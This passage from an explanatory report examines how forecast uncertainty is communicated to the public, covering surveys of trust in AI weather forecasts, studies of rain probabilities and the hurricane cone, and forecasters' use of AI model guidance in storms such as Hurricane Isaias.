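People may trust a forecast less when they know it comes from AI, which could counteract any trust they place in the picture. The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* (2026) reports a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults. About 80% said they would be confident using physics-based forecasts to make weather-related decisions, both for everyday matters and for important events, compared with about 40% for possible AI forecasts. About 78% thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, compared with about 45% for AI forecasts.

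According to TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast*, 30% were "very confident" in traditional methods and 11% in machine learning.

Part of the gap reflects lack of knowledge more than distrust. According to the Met Office's blog post about the survey, *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, about a fifth of respondents answered "don't know" when asked how accurate AI forecasts would be, against less than 1% for physics-based forecasts. So among those who gave an opinion, roughly 56% thought AI forecasts were accurate and 79% thought physics-based ones were, which narrows the gap from 33 percentage points to about 23. Edward Pope, who led the research, calls the public's attitude "rational scepticism", since AI forecasts aren't yet routinely available to them. The Met Office plans to repeat the survey.

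The respondents judged a description of a technology without seeing an AI forecast map, so the survey can't show how they would react to a realistic one. What people say about a technology may also differ from how they use its products.

### Does distrust of the label offset trust in the picture?

The label can only affect people who see it and believe it. A generated rain map can look just like a radar image. The Met Office says machine learning has long been part of its forecasting process, although it doesn't use purely AI models in its operational forecasts. Someone who sees a sharp map in an app or a social media post may not know which kind of model made it.

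Even a visible label would be a poor substitute for a statement of uncertainty, because it is the same for every forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer takes any sharp map with rain over A to mean a 90% chance of rain there, and that the words "AI forecast" lower this to 50%. The viewer would then assume a 50% chance however likely the rain was.

| Situation | Chance of rain at A, from a calibrated ensemble | Viewer's estimate, no label | Viewer's estimate, AI label |
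|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains make rain at A nearly certain | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| The rain band may hit A or B | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| The map is an outlier among the members | 10% | 90% | 50% |

With the label, the viewer puts the chance of rain at 50% in all three situations. That happens to be correct for the rain band, but it is still far too high for the outlier and is now far too low for the nearly certain rain. If the three situations were equally common, it would rain at A on 53% of these days, so the viewer's estimate would be about right on average but useless for deciding when to act. Someone who takes precautions when the chance of rain reaches 60% would never take them with the label and always take them without it.

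Smallman and St. John criticize the warning on car mirrors, "Objects in mirror are closer than they appear", because drivers learn from it that they may misjudge a distance, but not by how much. An AI label has the same weakness. It may also discourage people from using good forecasts, since AI ensembles have beaten physics-based ones on many measures.

According to the website AI World, three experiments by Eppler (2026) with 2,580 participants in total found that highly realistic AI-generated disaster images intensified viewers' emotions but reduced their trust in the source. Trust fell most when viewers suspected or learned that the images were artificial. A person might therefore distrust the sender and still feel alarmed by the picture. The images didn't increase support for climate action. The experiments concerned climate messages, so they don't show whether viewers thought the pictured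 disaster was more likely.

The hurricane experiment found a similar split, in which the photograph changed what people planned to do but not how much they believed the forecast. If pictures and labels act on different things, a warning label could lower trust in the forecast service without correcting an exaggerated sense of danger.

Stating a forecast's confidence does seem to affect decisions in a more useful way. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used forecasts with varying likelihoods of crossing a threshold to decide whether to turn something off. Each forecast had a low-confidence caption, a high-confidence caption, or no caption. When the likelihood was 25%, the low-confidence caption made people more likely to turn it off than the high-confidence caption or no caption did. At 50% and 75%, it made them less likely to. At 95%, people were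 most likely to turn it off when they saw the high-confidence caption.

The low-confidence caption therefore tended to make decisions less extreme, which is a sensible response to a doubtful forecast. It also changed decisions compared with no caption, so people don't seem to treat a forecast without a caption as doubtful. But the forecasts in this experiment already displayed some uncertainty, which a single sharp weather map does not, so people could react differently to a map without a caption.

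## What have forecasters learned about presenting uncertainty?

Weather services have published the uncertainty in their forecasts for about sixty years, first as percentages and later also on maps, and psychologists have tested both on the public. In these experiments, people generally made better decisions when given probabilities, and trusted the forecasts a little more. But many also mistook uncertainty for a description of the weather itself, reading a 30% chance of rain as rain for 30% of the day, or a widening hurricane cone as a growing hurricane.

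### What a 30% chance of rain means

The US National Weather Service began issuing probability forecasts for rain and snow nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984). The Service defines the probability of precipitation as the chance that a measurable amount falls at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. If the forecasts are calibrated, a town that gets a 30% forecast on ten days should see rain on about three of them.

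Supporters expected numbers to be clearer than words such as "likely", which people interpret in many ways. To find out whether they were, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, surveyed 750 people in public places in five cities. They asked which of three readings of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" was the most appropriate:

- It will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region.
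- It will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time.
- It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

The reading about days is the correct one, and the only one that leaves open whether it will rain at all. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose it, compared with between a fifth and a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. People in those four cities most often chose the reading about time, and they judged the correct reading the least appropriate of the three. A few people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

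Familiarity with rain probabilities helped only a little. New York's media had reported them since 1965, Amsterdam's since 1975 and Berlin's since the late 1980s, while Milan had them only on the internet and the Athens media didn't report them. After 27 years of exposure, people in Amsterdam did no better than people in cities with less. Across all five cities, people who had lived with such forecasts for a larger share of their lives chose the correct interpretation more often, but the correlation was only 0.2.

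Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the forecasts more than the public, because a bare percentage leaves unclear what it is a percentage of. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients they had a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist then began telling patients that three to five of every ten people taking the drug had such problems, and the patients seemed less anxious. Official explanations of rain forecasts have sometimes added to the confusion. In 2002 the Dutch weather service's website explained a 30% to 70% chance of rain as both "possible" and "in some places", which mixes up the chance of rain with the area it covers.

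The misreadings made little difference to one everyday decision. When asked what chance of rain would make them take an umbrella on an hour's errand, people who chose the correct reading gave an average of 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for those who chose the reading about time and 50.6% for those who chose the reading about area. But the reading about time could badly mislead someone who needs to know whether it will rain at all, such as a farmer waiting to harvest, because it implies that rain is certain and only its duration is in doubt.

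People who read a 50% chance of rain as rain over half the region can also be right by accident. If the rain band is certain to hit either A or B, and each has a 50% chance, half the region will get rain. But each place would also have a 50% chance if a large front were equally likely to soak both or miss both.

### Do probabilities improve decisions?

Susan Joslyn's laboratory at the University of Washington has studied this question through games in which participants use forecasts to make decisions and can win small sums. In one game, described in detail in LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), each participant managed a road maintenance company through 120 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of a virtual budget. Leaving them unsalted cost nothing on a mild night, but $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was therefore cheaper on average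 whenever the chance of freezing exceeded one in six, or about 17%.

Everyone received a single forecast of the overnight low, such as 35°F (about 2°C). Some were also told the chance of freezing, such as 20%. With that chance, the expected penalty for not salting is 0.2 × $6,000 = $1,200, so the company should salt even though the forecast low is above freezing. Another group received the same chance as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). A last group received advice on whether to salt instead of the odds, and a computer had correctly calculated that advice from the odds.

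The table covers the 150 participants who started with the more accurate forecasts. The loss is how much worse their choices were, on average, than the best choice given the odds.

| Added to the temperature forecast | Average loss per night | Trust, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 |
| Advice to salt or not | $293 | 2.21 |
| Chance as a percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Chance as a frequency | $205 | 2.82 |

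Both groups that knew the odds did significantly better than the group with the temperature alone. Advice alone didn't help significantly, even though participants would have made perfect choices if they had always followed it. When LeClerc raised the average forecast error from about 3.3°F to 6.5°F for half of the nights, everyone's choices got worse, but less so for people who knew the odds.

Participants who saw percentages were less likely to salt the roads needlessly than those who saw only the temperature (10% against 30%), but more likely to leave them unsalted when the odds favored salting (65% against 51%). The benefit of knowing the odds also depended on which forecasts people saw first. Among the other 134 participants, who started with the less accurate forecasts, the type of forecast made no difference to the quality of their decisions.

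Later work from the same laboratory dealt with forecasts that change. Forecasters sometimes hesitate to revise a public forecast because they fear people will trust them less, and NOAA treats consistency as good practice. But newer forecasts are usually more accurate, so holding back a revision may leave people with worse information.

Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, tested this on 398 students. In each of 130 rounds, students saw Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts of Wednesday's snow, then advised a school whether to close. The forecasts came largely from the record of a February 2017 snowstorm in the eastern United States. Students lost two points for advising the school to close, and six for advising it to stay open if at least 6 inches (15 cm) of snow fell. Half the students also saw the chance of that much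 snow.

Students given probabilities in their forecasts rated their trust at 3.99 on a six-point scale, against 3.82 for the others. Errors reduced trust in both groups, but slightly less with probabilities. For each extra inch of error in Tuesday's forecast, the odds of a lower trust rating rose by about 13% with probabilities and 17% without. The students given probabilities also made better decisions, though the average gain was only 0.06 points per school.

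Changing the forecast between Monday and Tuesday slightly increased trust, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The larger the change, the more the students trusted the forecasts, and the effect was stronger with probabilities. In the laboratory's earlier experiments, which used changes of about 2 inches, revisions reduced trust, although errors reduced it more. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that a revision may alert people to the uncertainty and make them more cautious. The conflicting results don't settle whether revisions help, but they give forecasters little reason to withhold a better forecast just to look consistent.

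Probabilities may help only if they are calibrated. Burgeno and Joslyn describe an earlier experiment in which the event happened half the time whatever probability the forecast gave, and adding the probabilities had no effect. They therefore adjusted some of the probabilities in the snow experiment to match how often heavy snow fell. A percentage from an overconfident ensemble would reassure people without helping them.

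The broader evidence is consistent with the Washington experiments. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, a systematic review, concludes that when probabilities are presented well, average people can understand and use them, and generally make better decisions as a result. *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) adds that the benefits extend to a broad range of users and don't depend on higher education.

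These results come from simplified decisions about small amounts of money, made mostly by students. A family deciding whether to flee a hurricane also has to weigh the cost of a hotel, the care of relatives and the fear of looting. Research from other fields fills only some of the gap. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, a review of reviews on how to explain risk, found that most of those reviews concern health and that studies from North America and Europe dominate.

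### Official advice and its limits

*Communicating Forecast Uncertainty*, a chapter of a National Academies report on weather and flood forecasts in the United States, calls communication the critical link between producing information about uncertainty and using it. In *Visual Communication of Probabilistic Information to Enhance Decision Support*, Heggli, Hatchett and colleagues report that the National Weather Service has asked its regional offices to use more probabilities. They recommend that a graphic of probabilities also explain the possible impacts and how people can protect themselves.

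MacPherson-Krutsky, Brand and Lindell (2020), in *Does updating natural hazard maps to reflect best practices increase viewer comprehension*, collected recommendations for hazard maps from earlier research. These include giving each probability as both a percentage and a frequency, such as "30%" and "3 in 10", and showing landmarks so that viewers can find their own location. They also include avoiding terms such as "low" and "high", because people attach very different numbers to them.

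The researchers then redesigned an interactive hazard map to follow these recommendations and tested it against the existing version on 75 students. The students who used the new map didn't understand it significantly better. The existing map may already have been better than most, and with 75 people the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, a designer who follows every recommendation has to test the result on viewers to find out whether it works.

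### How the hurricane cone works

The best-known map of forecast uncertainty is the US National Hurricane Center's cone, introduced in 2002, which starts at a storm's current position and widens along its forecast path. Henson (2026) recalls in *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season* that earlier maps showed only a line for the forecast path, and that forecasters had to urge people not to focus on that "skinny line".

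Forecasters first predict where the centre of the storm will be after 12 hours, 24 hours and so on, up to five days. The National Hurricane Center then draws an imaginary circle around each predicted position, large enough to have contained two-thirds of its forecast errors at that lead time over the past five years. The cone is the outline around all the circles. These are the Atlantic circles for 2026, converted from the nautical miles in the Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*.

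| Time ahead | Radius of the circle |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 46 km |
| 24 hours | 72 km |
| 2 days | 115 km |
| 3 days | 176 km |
| 4 days | 248 km |
| 5 days | 370 km |

A storm's centre should fall outside each circle about a third of the time. The cone covers only the centre's likely path, and strong wind, heavy rain and the storm surge (the sea water that the storm pushes ashore) can reach far outside it. Every Atlantic storm in a season also gets circles of the same size, even if an ensemble's members agree closely on one storm and scatter widely on another.

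Many people think the cone contains every path a storm could take, a misreading researchers call the containment effect. Henson cites a survey of more than 2,800 Floridians, published in 2022, in which nearly half made this mistake. Better-educated respondents were sometimes more likely to misinterpret parts of the graphic.

Hurricane Ian showed in September 2022 how harmful such mistakes can be. Less than 36 hours before landfall, the official forecast line pointed at Tampa Bay, but Ian turned towards the right-hand edge of the cone and came ashore near Fort Myers, in Lee County. Its storm surge caused major flooding well outside the cone, as far south as Naples. According to Axios' *The National Hurricane Center's new, experimental forecast cone* (2024), Ian killed 72 people in Lee County, and survivors told reporters they had thought the core of the storm was heading for Tampa. Officials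 said the county wasn't in the cone three days before landfall, but Axios reports that the area was in it, though not near the centre line.

People seem to have misread the cone in two ways, by treating its edge as the limit of danger and by treating its middle as the forecast. Neither account measures how many people stayed because of the graphic. Many things influence a decision to evacuate, and residents of Tampa and Fort Myers had also heard warnings on television and from local officials.

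### A cone or a set of tracks

Instead of a cone, forecasters can draw a set of possible storm tracks, much as an ensemble chart does. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) compared the two displays in experiments with University of Utah students, few of whom had ever experienced a hurricane. Both displays showed the same forecasts, which the researchers made from the records of two real storms.

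In the first experiment, which analyzed responses from 179 students, each student saw either cones or sets of tracks, with a red dot marking an oil rig. The researchers told them to assume that the hurricane would hit the rig. Some then estimated the storm's size when it arrived, and others the strength of its winds, both on a nine-step scale that started from the storm's current value. Neither display contained any information about changes in size or strength, so the best answer was always "no change".

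Students who saw the cone thought the storm would grow. At the centre of the forecast, their estimates of its size rose by 0.69 steps more than those of students who saw tracks, and their estimates of its wind by 0.85 steps more.

| Statement | Agreed after seeing the cone | Agreed after seeing the tracks |
|---|---|---|
| The display shows the hurricane getting larger over time | 70% | 39% |
| The forecasters are less certain about the path as time passes | 39% | 53% |

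Most people who saw the cone had therefore read its width as the size of the storm and inferred stronger winds from that. The same group had found this effect in an earlier experiment, where people who saw a cone expected more damage at a later point on the path and people who saw tracks expected less.

Students who saw the tracks expected weaker winds at rigs farther from the centre, by about 0.4 steps for every 100 km, twice the decline among students who saw the cone. The researchers see this partly as evidence that the students had understood the forecast, because sparse tracks do mean that a storm is less likely to pass. But the students had been told to assume that the storm would hit the rig, so they seem to have mistaken a low probability for a low wind speed. This is the same kind of mistake as taking a wide cone to mean a large storm.

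The second experiment tested whether people give too much weight to a single track. Forty-three students each saw 32 maps with two oil rigs about 100 km apart, at the same time in the forecast, and chose the rig that would suffer more damage. One rig always lay exactly on a track. The tracks are only a sample of the possible paths, so lying on one adds little to a rig's risk, and the rig nearer the centre of the forecast was always the better choice.

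When the nearer rig lay on a track, students chose the farther one in 12 of 688 cases. When the farther rig lay on a track, they chose it in 304 of 688, or 44%. In a third experiment, 35 other students could also answer that the damage would be equal, and did so in about a fifth of cases. In the rest, they chose the farther rig in 238 of 420 cases when it lay on a track and in 1 of 481 when it didn't.

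A new set of equally good tracks would have put the lines in different places and changed many of those choices. Padilla and colleagues still consider sets of tracks a promising alternative to summary graphics such as the cone, but they advise designers to choose according to the task. The tracks gave people a general idea of where a storm may go with fewer mistakes about its size, but the individual lines misled people about particular places, which is what most residents want to know about.

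Symbols that show uncertainty can work well if people know what their size means. In *Where Are You?*, Hegarty, Friedman and colleagues showed 85 students maps with two smartphone estimates of their position and told them that a larger symbol meant a less certain estimate. Half the students placed themselves between the two symbols but closer to the smaller one, which is roughly what a statistician would do. The students used the same strategies whether the estimates appeared as circles with a clear edge or as patches that faded outwards, although the type of symbol affected how consistent their answers were.

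The fading came from a known probability distribution, so differences in darkness matched specific differences in likelihood, unlike the blur in a deterministic network's rain map.

### The cone in 2026

The National Hurricane Center made several changes to its forecast cone for the 2026 hurricane season. Since about 15 May, the standard graphic has shown hurricane and tropical storm watches and warnings inland as well as along the coast, according to the National Weather Service's *Operational Implementation of the National Hurricane Center Tropical Cyclone Track* (2026). Diagonal pink and blue lines mark places under both a hurricane watch and a tropical storm warning. The Center had tested the inland warnings for two seasons, and users strongly supported them.

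The warnings help with part of what the cone leaves out, because they show where dangerous wind is expected instead of where the storm's centre may go. The new graphic may also have lost a useful cue, because it uses solid shading throughout, whereas the old one filled days four and five with dots. Viewers now have to tell from the cone's width alone that the later forecast is less certain, and most students in the Utah experiment read that width as the size of the storm.

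The National Hurricane Center (2026) reports that its 2026 Atlantic cone is about 4% to 8% smaller than the 2025 one because its forecasts have improved. The cone shows only the probable path of a storm's centre, and hurricanes haven't become smaller, so more of the damage from a typical storm will fall outside a narrower cone. The containment effect may therefore do more harm as forecasts improve.

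The Center also tested a different cone alongside the standard one in 2026 and invited comments until 30 November. The new cone uses ellipses instead of circles, with one measure for errors in a storm's speed and another for errors in its direction. The Center expects a storm's centre to stay within each ellipse 90% of the time. According to Henson, timing errors tend to be larger than direction errors, especially after four or five days. The circles combine the two, which makes the standard cone too wide for its length. The new cone is therefore mostly longer than the standard one, and only slightly wider.

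According to the Center's descriptions, the axes of each ellipse are based on the 90th percentile of the two kinds of error, but it is unclear whether the Center took each percentile separately. If it did, and the errors were independent and followed bell curves, each ellipse would contain the storm's centre only about 74% of the time. Either the Center combines the two errors in some other way, or the true coverage is below 90%. Comparing the ellipses with the 2026 storms would show which.

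A higher percentage isn't automatically better, because a much larger cone would put more people inside it year after year without serious damage, and some might stop paying attention. The choice of percentage also changes how people act on the same forecast. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* describes earlier experiments in which participants decided whether to cut off electricity in high winds to prevent fires. They were more cautious when the chart showed a 95% range than when it showed a 50% range, possibly because they looked only at whether the shaded area crossed the danger line. If residents treat the hurricane cone the same way, the step from 67% to 90% will make some of them more cautious about the same storm.

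The Center handles storm surge differently. It bases its flooding map on an ensemble of simulated storms that vary in position, speed, strength and size. At each place, the map shows the water level that flooding has a 10% chance of exceeding. The Center describes this as a reasonable worst case for any single location.

The map as a whole does not show one possible flood, though. A similar map of the rain band would show 10 mm/h at both A and B, since each has a 50% chance of that much rain. That map would suit a resident of A who wants to prepare for the worst, but an official who took it for a picture of Thursday's weather would expect both places to flood, which can't happen.

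### Interactive displays and forecasters' confidence

Recent research has studied letting viewers choose how much uncertainty they see. Hu, Endert and Xiong (2026), in *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations*, showed people humidity forecasts for two cities, either as a shaded range or as several separate forecasts. Some participants could control the display, and others saw a fixed version with the same information.

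People trusted the interactive displays more and predicted a larger difference in humidity between the two cities, but their confidence in their predictions didn't change significantly. Both groups had the same data, so the controls themselves seem to have changed what people took from the forecast. This is a reason for caution, because more trust is an improvement only if people also read the forecast correctly.

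Forecasters may also need to show doubts that an ensemble doesn't cover, such as when they know that a model handles a certain kind of storm badly. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, a study of three experiments with 923 participants in total, captions stating low or high confidence changed people's decisions. The study also tested ways to show confidence without relying on words, using color, transparency or blur, either in icons below a chart of forecast wind or on the chart's shaded range of likely speeds. Several of these worked about as well as the captions.

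The results show that people take account of stated confidence, but not that it helps them. Participants decided whether to switch off an electrical circuit before the wind became dangerous, and the researchers paid them according to outcomes that matched the percentages in the charts. The best choice was to leave the circuit on when the chance of dangerous wind was 25% or less and switch it off when it was 50% or more, whatever the stated confidence. Outside an experiment, a forecaster's low confidence may be a good reason to discount a percentage. For confidence ratings to be useful, they need to be checked against outcomes, as probabilities do, and forecasts rated "high" should turn out better than those rated "low".

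### What carries over to generated pictures

A percentage printed under a generated map would be even harder to interpret than "a 30% chance of rain." A sampled rain map gives a value for each of thousands of grid points, and the chance that Thursday's rain will match all of them is practically zero. So a "40% likely" caption has to name the specific event on the map it refers to, such as more than 25 mm of rain in a particular town on Thursday.

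Experience with the cone suggests that viewers will read any shape on a map as weather unless something stops them. If a designer drew the chance of rain in the colors and textures of a radar image, rather than as a plain outline or a fading patch, viewers could easily mistake a wide area of moderate chance for a wide area of moderate rain. Realism makes this mistake more likely if people trust lifelike displays too readily, as the Navy studies of naive realism suggest.

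Publishing many realistic maps instead of one would show that the forecast is uncertain, but the experiments with tracks suggest that it would mislead people in another way. People given a set of maps will probably look for their own homes first. The table shows how often at least one map in a set would put the storm over a particular house, if the ensemble is calibrated and its members are independent samples.

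| True chance that the storm hits the house | At least one hit among 10 maps | At least one hit among 50 maps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Practically always |

With 50 maps, nearly everyone with a 10% chance of being hit would find a detailed picture of the storm over their own street. If they gave that map too much weight, as the students did with a track that crossed an oil rig, they would overestimate the danger. With only ten maps, about a third of people at the same risk would find no hit, and some might conclude that they were safe.

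The students in Utah gave too much weight to thin lines on a plain map, which nobody could mistake for an observation. A generated map also shows how heavy the rain would be and which neighborhoods it would reach, so a single map that shows the storm hitting a viewer's home may be even harder to ignore. The experiments didn't include realistic maps, so this is a guess. But the size of the effect with plain lines is a reason not to assume that a gallery of ten or fifty sharp forecasts will give people the right odds. Viewers may also need the count, such as "5 of these 50 maps put the storm over your town", and the experiments with frequencies suggest that they could use it.

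## How have forecasters used AI guidance in real storms?

Professional forecasters compare the output of many models, which they call guidance, before they issue a warning. The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live forecasts in 2025. In October 2026 it relied partly on Google DeepMind's hurricane model to forecast the path of Hurricane Isaias, and that model was more accurate than the physics-based models. AI models have done worse in other storms. These cases show which models were most accurate, but they reveal little about whether the models' forecasts conveyed enough uncertainty.

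### How forecasters decide what to trust

For *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 US National Weather Service (NWS) forecasters between October 2021 and May 2022. Each reviewed one of two experimental AI products that forecast up to 36 hours ahead. Nine saw a neural network that estimates the chance that a storm will be a supercell (a rotating storm that often brings hail or tornadoes), part of a line of storms, or disorganized. Seven saw a model that estimates the chance of hail at least 2.54 cm across.

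The forecasters rated each product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, first after a short introduction and again after reading more about it. The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three of the seven who saw the hail product declined to give one because they knew too little about it.

Fourteen of the 16 forecasters trusted the product more when given information about how well it had performed, and several mentioned the reliability diagram. The other two said they needed more explanation to interpret the statistics. In a survey before the interviews, at least half the forecasters also considered it essential to know how a product fails and how it compares with other guidance.

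Appearance seems to have mattered too. Forecasters whose first rating was between 4 and 6 said the output looked realistic and matched their understanding of storms. They had not yet seen any performance figures, so they probably trusted the product partly because it looked realistic. But both products gave probabilities, so the interviews don't show how forecasters would treat a single sharp map.

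Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, 2024) combined these 16 interviews with 13 more, held until July 2023, about coastal fog forecasts. None of the 29 forecasters opposed the use of AI. Twelve learned only at the end that the product they had reviewed was AI, and none of the twelve thought less of it for that reason. The British public, by contrast, told the Met Office it had much less confidence in AI forecasts than in physics-based ones.

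The forecasters' main technical worry was extreme weather. One said they would trust a physics-based model over an AI model trained on only one extreme event in a county. Others feared that colleagues would rely on AI products in situations unlike the training data, or that the forecasts would change sharply from one run to the next. Some also held mistaken beliefs that could make them trust AI too much, such as that a model keeps learning from each forecast it makes. Most models are trained once and retrained only occasionally.

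Wirz and colleagues caution that opponents of AI may have declined to take part or kept their views to themselves. The interviews also ended before the Weather Service ran global AI models operationally.

The Storm Prediction Center, which forecasts tornadoes and severe thunderstorms for the Weather Service, has more practical experience with AI guidance. *Lessons Learned from the Development and Implementation of AI Forecast Guidance* (Harrison, Jirak and Marsh, 2026) reports that the Center uses machine-learning models for tornadoes, severe wind, hail and wildfires, and that several challenges may have slowed their adoption. The published summary of the talk doesn't name the challenges, so it's unclear whether doubts about uncertainty were among them.

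*Assessing the Skill and Sensitivity of AI-Generated Global NWP Emulators*, by Harrison, Supinie and colleagues, describes a blind test that the Center helped to run in 2025. Participants in an annual forecasting experiment rated seven-day forecasts without knowing which model had made them, comparing each forecast with the analysis, the best estimate of the weather that followed. When the AI models started from American data, participants rated all but one of them above the American physics-based model. When the models started from European data, most scored about the same as ECMWF's physics-based model, and ECMWF's own AI model scored highest.

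The exception was Aurora, whose maps were much smoother than the others and often had very weak winds. Participants rated it lower, which is reasonable if they wanted to know how strong the winds could get. But seven days ahead, a smooth map can have a lower average error than a detailed one, so the rating doesn't show that Aurora was less accurate. Like the Met Office forecasters who ranked DeepMind's rain maps, the participants judged single forecasts against a known outcome, so they had no uncertainty to assess.

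### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias formed in the southern Gulf of Mexico on 6 October 2026. According to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026), the physics-based models favored a weaker, slower storm that would land near Louisiana or Mississippi. The AI models favored a stronger, faster one that would land near Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, on the evening of 9 October, with winds of 105 mph (169 km/h).

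DeepMind's model produces an ensemble, but the Hurricane Center's forecasters cite GDMI, the ensemble mean, which gives one track and doesn't show the spread. They weigh it against other models and HCCA, an aid that blends several models and corrects their usual biases.

The public saw several kinds of forecast. In its first bulletin, *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026), the Hurricane Center described the threat in words, telling people along the northern Gulf Coast to follow the storm closely and forecasting heavy rain from southeastern Louisiana to the Florida Panhandle. Klos (2026), in *Tropical Depression 9 Forms in the Gulf*, reported for the television channel WeatherNation that the Center expected landfall somewhere between New Orleans and Panama City Beach, a stretch of roughly 400 km. Klos included ensemble charts and pointed out that the forecasts in them disagreed.

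Destin is well inside that stretch. *Tropical Depression 9 likely to threaten the central or eastern Gulf Coast* (Lanza, 2026), a newsletter published the same day, focused on a narrower stretch of about 230 km, from Biloxi to Destin. The storm made landfall at the eastern end of the narrower stretch.

On 7 October the National Hurricane Center moved its forecast track for Hurricane Isaias east, though the track still lay west of GDMI and HCCA, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). Early the next morning, about 40 hours before landfall, the forecaster on duty wrote in the Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) that the physics-based models were still farther west and the AI models farther east. The official track leaned towards GDMI and HCCA, which the forecaster called "our best performing track guidance this year."

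A line through the positions in that forecast crosses the coast near the Alabama-Florida border, about 100 km west of Destin and roughly an hour later than the actual landfall. At that lead time the Center's cone extends roughly 100 km to each side of the track, so Isaias landed at about its eastern edge. The cone should miss about a third of the time, so this was not a failure. But people near Destin who looked only at the middle of the cone would have thought the storm was heading elsewhere, as many people in Lee County did before Hurricane Ian.

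The Center could have followed GDMI more closely, but its director, Michael Brennan, told NPR that forecasters use a blend of the best models because every storm poses different problems, and that human forecasters add continuity when models change sharply between updates (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). With Isaias, this approach made the track forecast somewhat less accurate but helped with the storm's strength, which the Center forecast better than DeepMind's model did. Two meteorologists told NPR that nobody fully knows why the AI model gets a forecast right, which is another reason not to rely on it alone.

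### Why one success doesn't show good calibration

After the storm, the company HurriLab compared the ensembles. Lowry reports that DeepMind's did best by a wide margin, followed by the AI ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA. The physics-based ensembles came last, with track errors more than double the five-year average. They predicted landfall too far west and at least a day late, while DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, three days ahead.

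HurriLab used the fair energy score, which works like the CRPS but measures distances between positions on a map, with a correction for ensemble size. Both scores reward well-calibrated uncertainty only when averaged over many storms. If storms like Isaias were just as likely to land 200 km farther west, an ensemble with every member at Destin would still have scored perfectly this time. A well-calibrated model could therefore have gotten DeepMind's excellent score if this storm was easy to predict, but so could an overconfident model that happened to be right.

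Lowry doesn't give the spread of the ensembles in kilometres or say whether any physics-based member predicted landfall at Destin. If none did, that alone wouldn't prove the physics-based ensembles were too narrow, because even a perfect ensemble occasionally misses the outcome.

A forecast from three weeks earlier shows why a single miss is also hard to interpret. *New Area to Watch Over the Middle Atlantic this Week* (Lowry, 2026) reported in mid-September that DeepMind's ensemble suggested a system in the middle of the Atlantic could become the season's first hurricane, while physics-based models gave less support for this. The first hurricane was instead Isaias, in October. That outcome would be unremarkable if the ensemble had given the earlier system a 30% chance of becoming a hurricane. A 95% chance would make it a reason for concern, though not proof of a fault.

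One storm is weak evidence of whether a model's probabilities are reliable. An overconfident model might give a 90% chance to events that happen only 60% of the time. When one of those events happens, it barely suggests that the model is calibrated, because a calibrated model would be right nine times in ten and this one is right six times in ten. A miss is stronger evidence of overconfidence, since it is four times as likely from the overconfident model. But a calibrated model also misses one in ten of these forecasts, and people notice a missed storm far more than nine correct forecasts.

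Spread and error can also differ in a single storm even when nothing is wrong. For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, NOAA describes a large spread among the models and a very challenging forecast. Yet the Hurricane Center's track forecast four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles (20 km), so the spread would look far too wide if judged by that storm alone.

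### A blizzard and two windstorms

AI models did worse than traditional ones at forecasting the blizzard that hit New York in February 2026. That ranking doesn't show how wide the AI ensembles were, whether they included the actual snowfall, or what forecasters and the public saw beforehand. If one ensemble gave heavy snow a 30% chance and another gave it 70%, the second would look better after a heavy snowfall, but either could be calibrated, and it would take many more storms to tell which. The blizzard is good evidence against relying on AI models alone, but no evidence that they were overconfident.

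Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts*, examined ECMWF's AI forecasts of two Atlantic windstorms, Éowyn in January 2025 and Amy in October 2025. The models captured the storms' tracks and the large-scale shape of their fronts well. But they smoothed out sharp contrasts and small areas of intense wind, and so underestimated the strongest winds. Leading AI models had made a similar error with Storm Ciarán in 2023.

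For each storm, the researchers studied one forecast from the deterministic AIFS Single and the control forecast of AIFS ENS, the ensemble member that starts from the unaltered analysis. The ensemble's training made the control forecast more realistic but didn't remove the problem. Karmouche and colleagues' summary gives no spread or probabilities, so readers can't tell from it whether other members reached the observed winds.

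The summary also doesn't describe what the public saw. Éowyn struck before ECMWF ran either AI system operationally, so the study shows what the models could do for that storm but not what official forecasts relied on.

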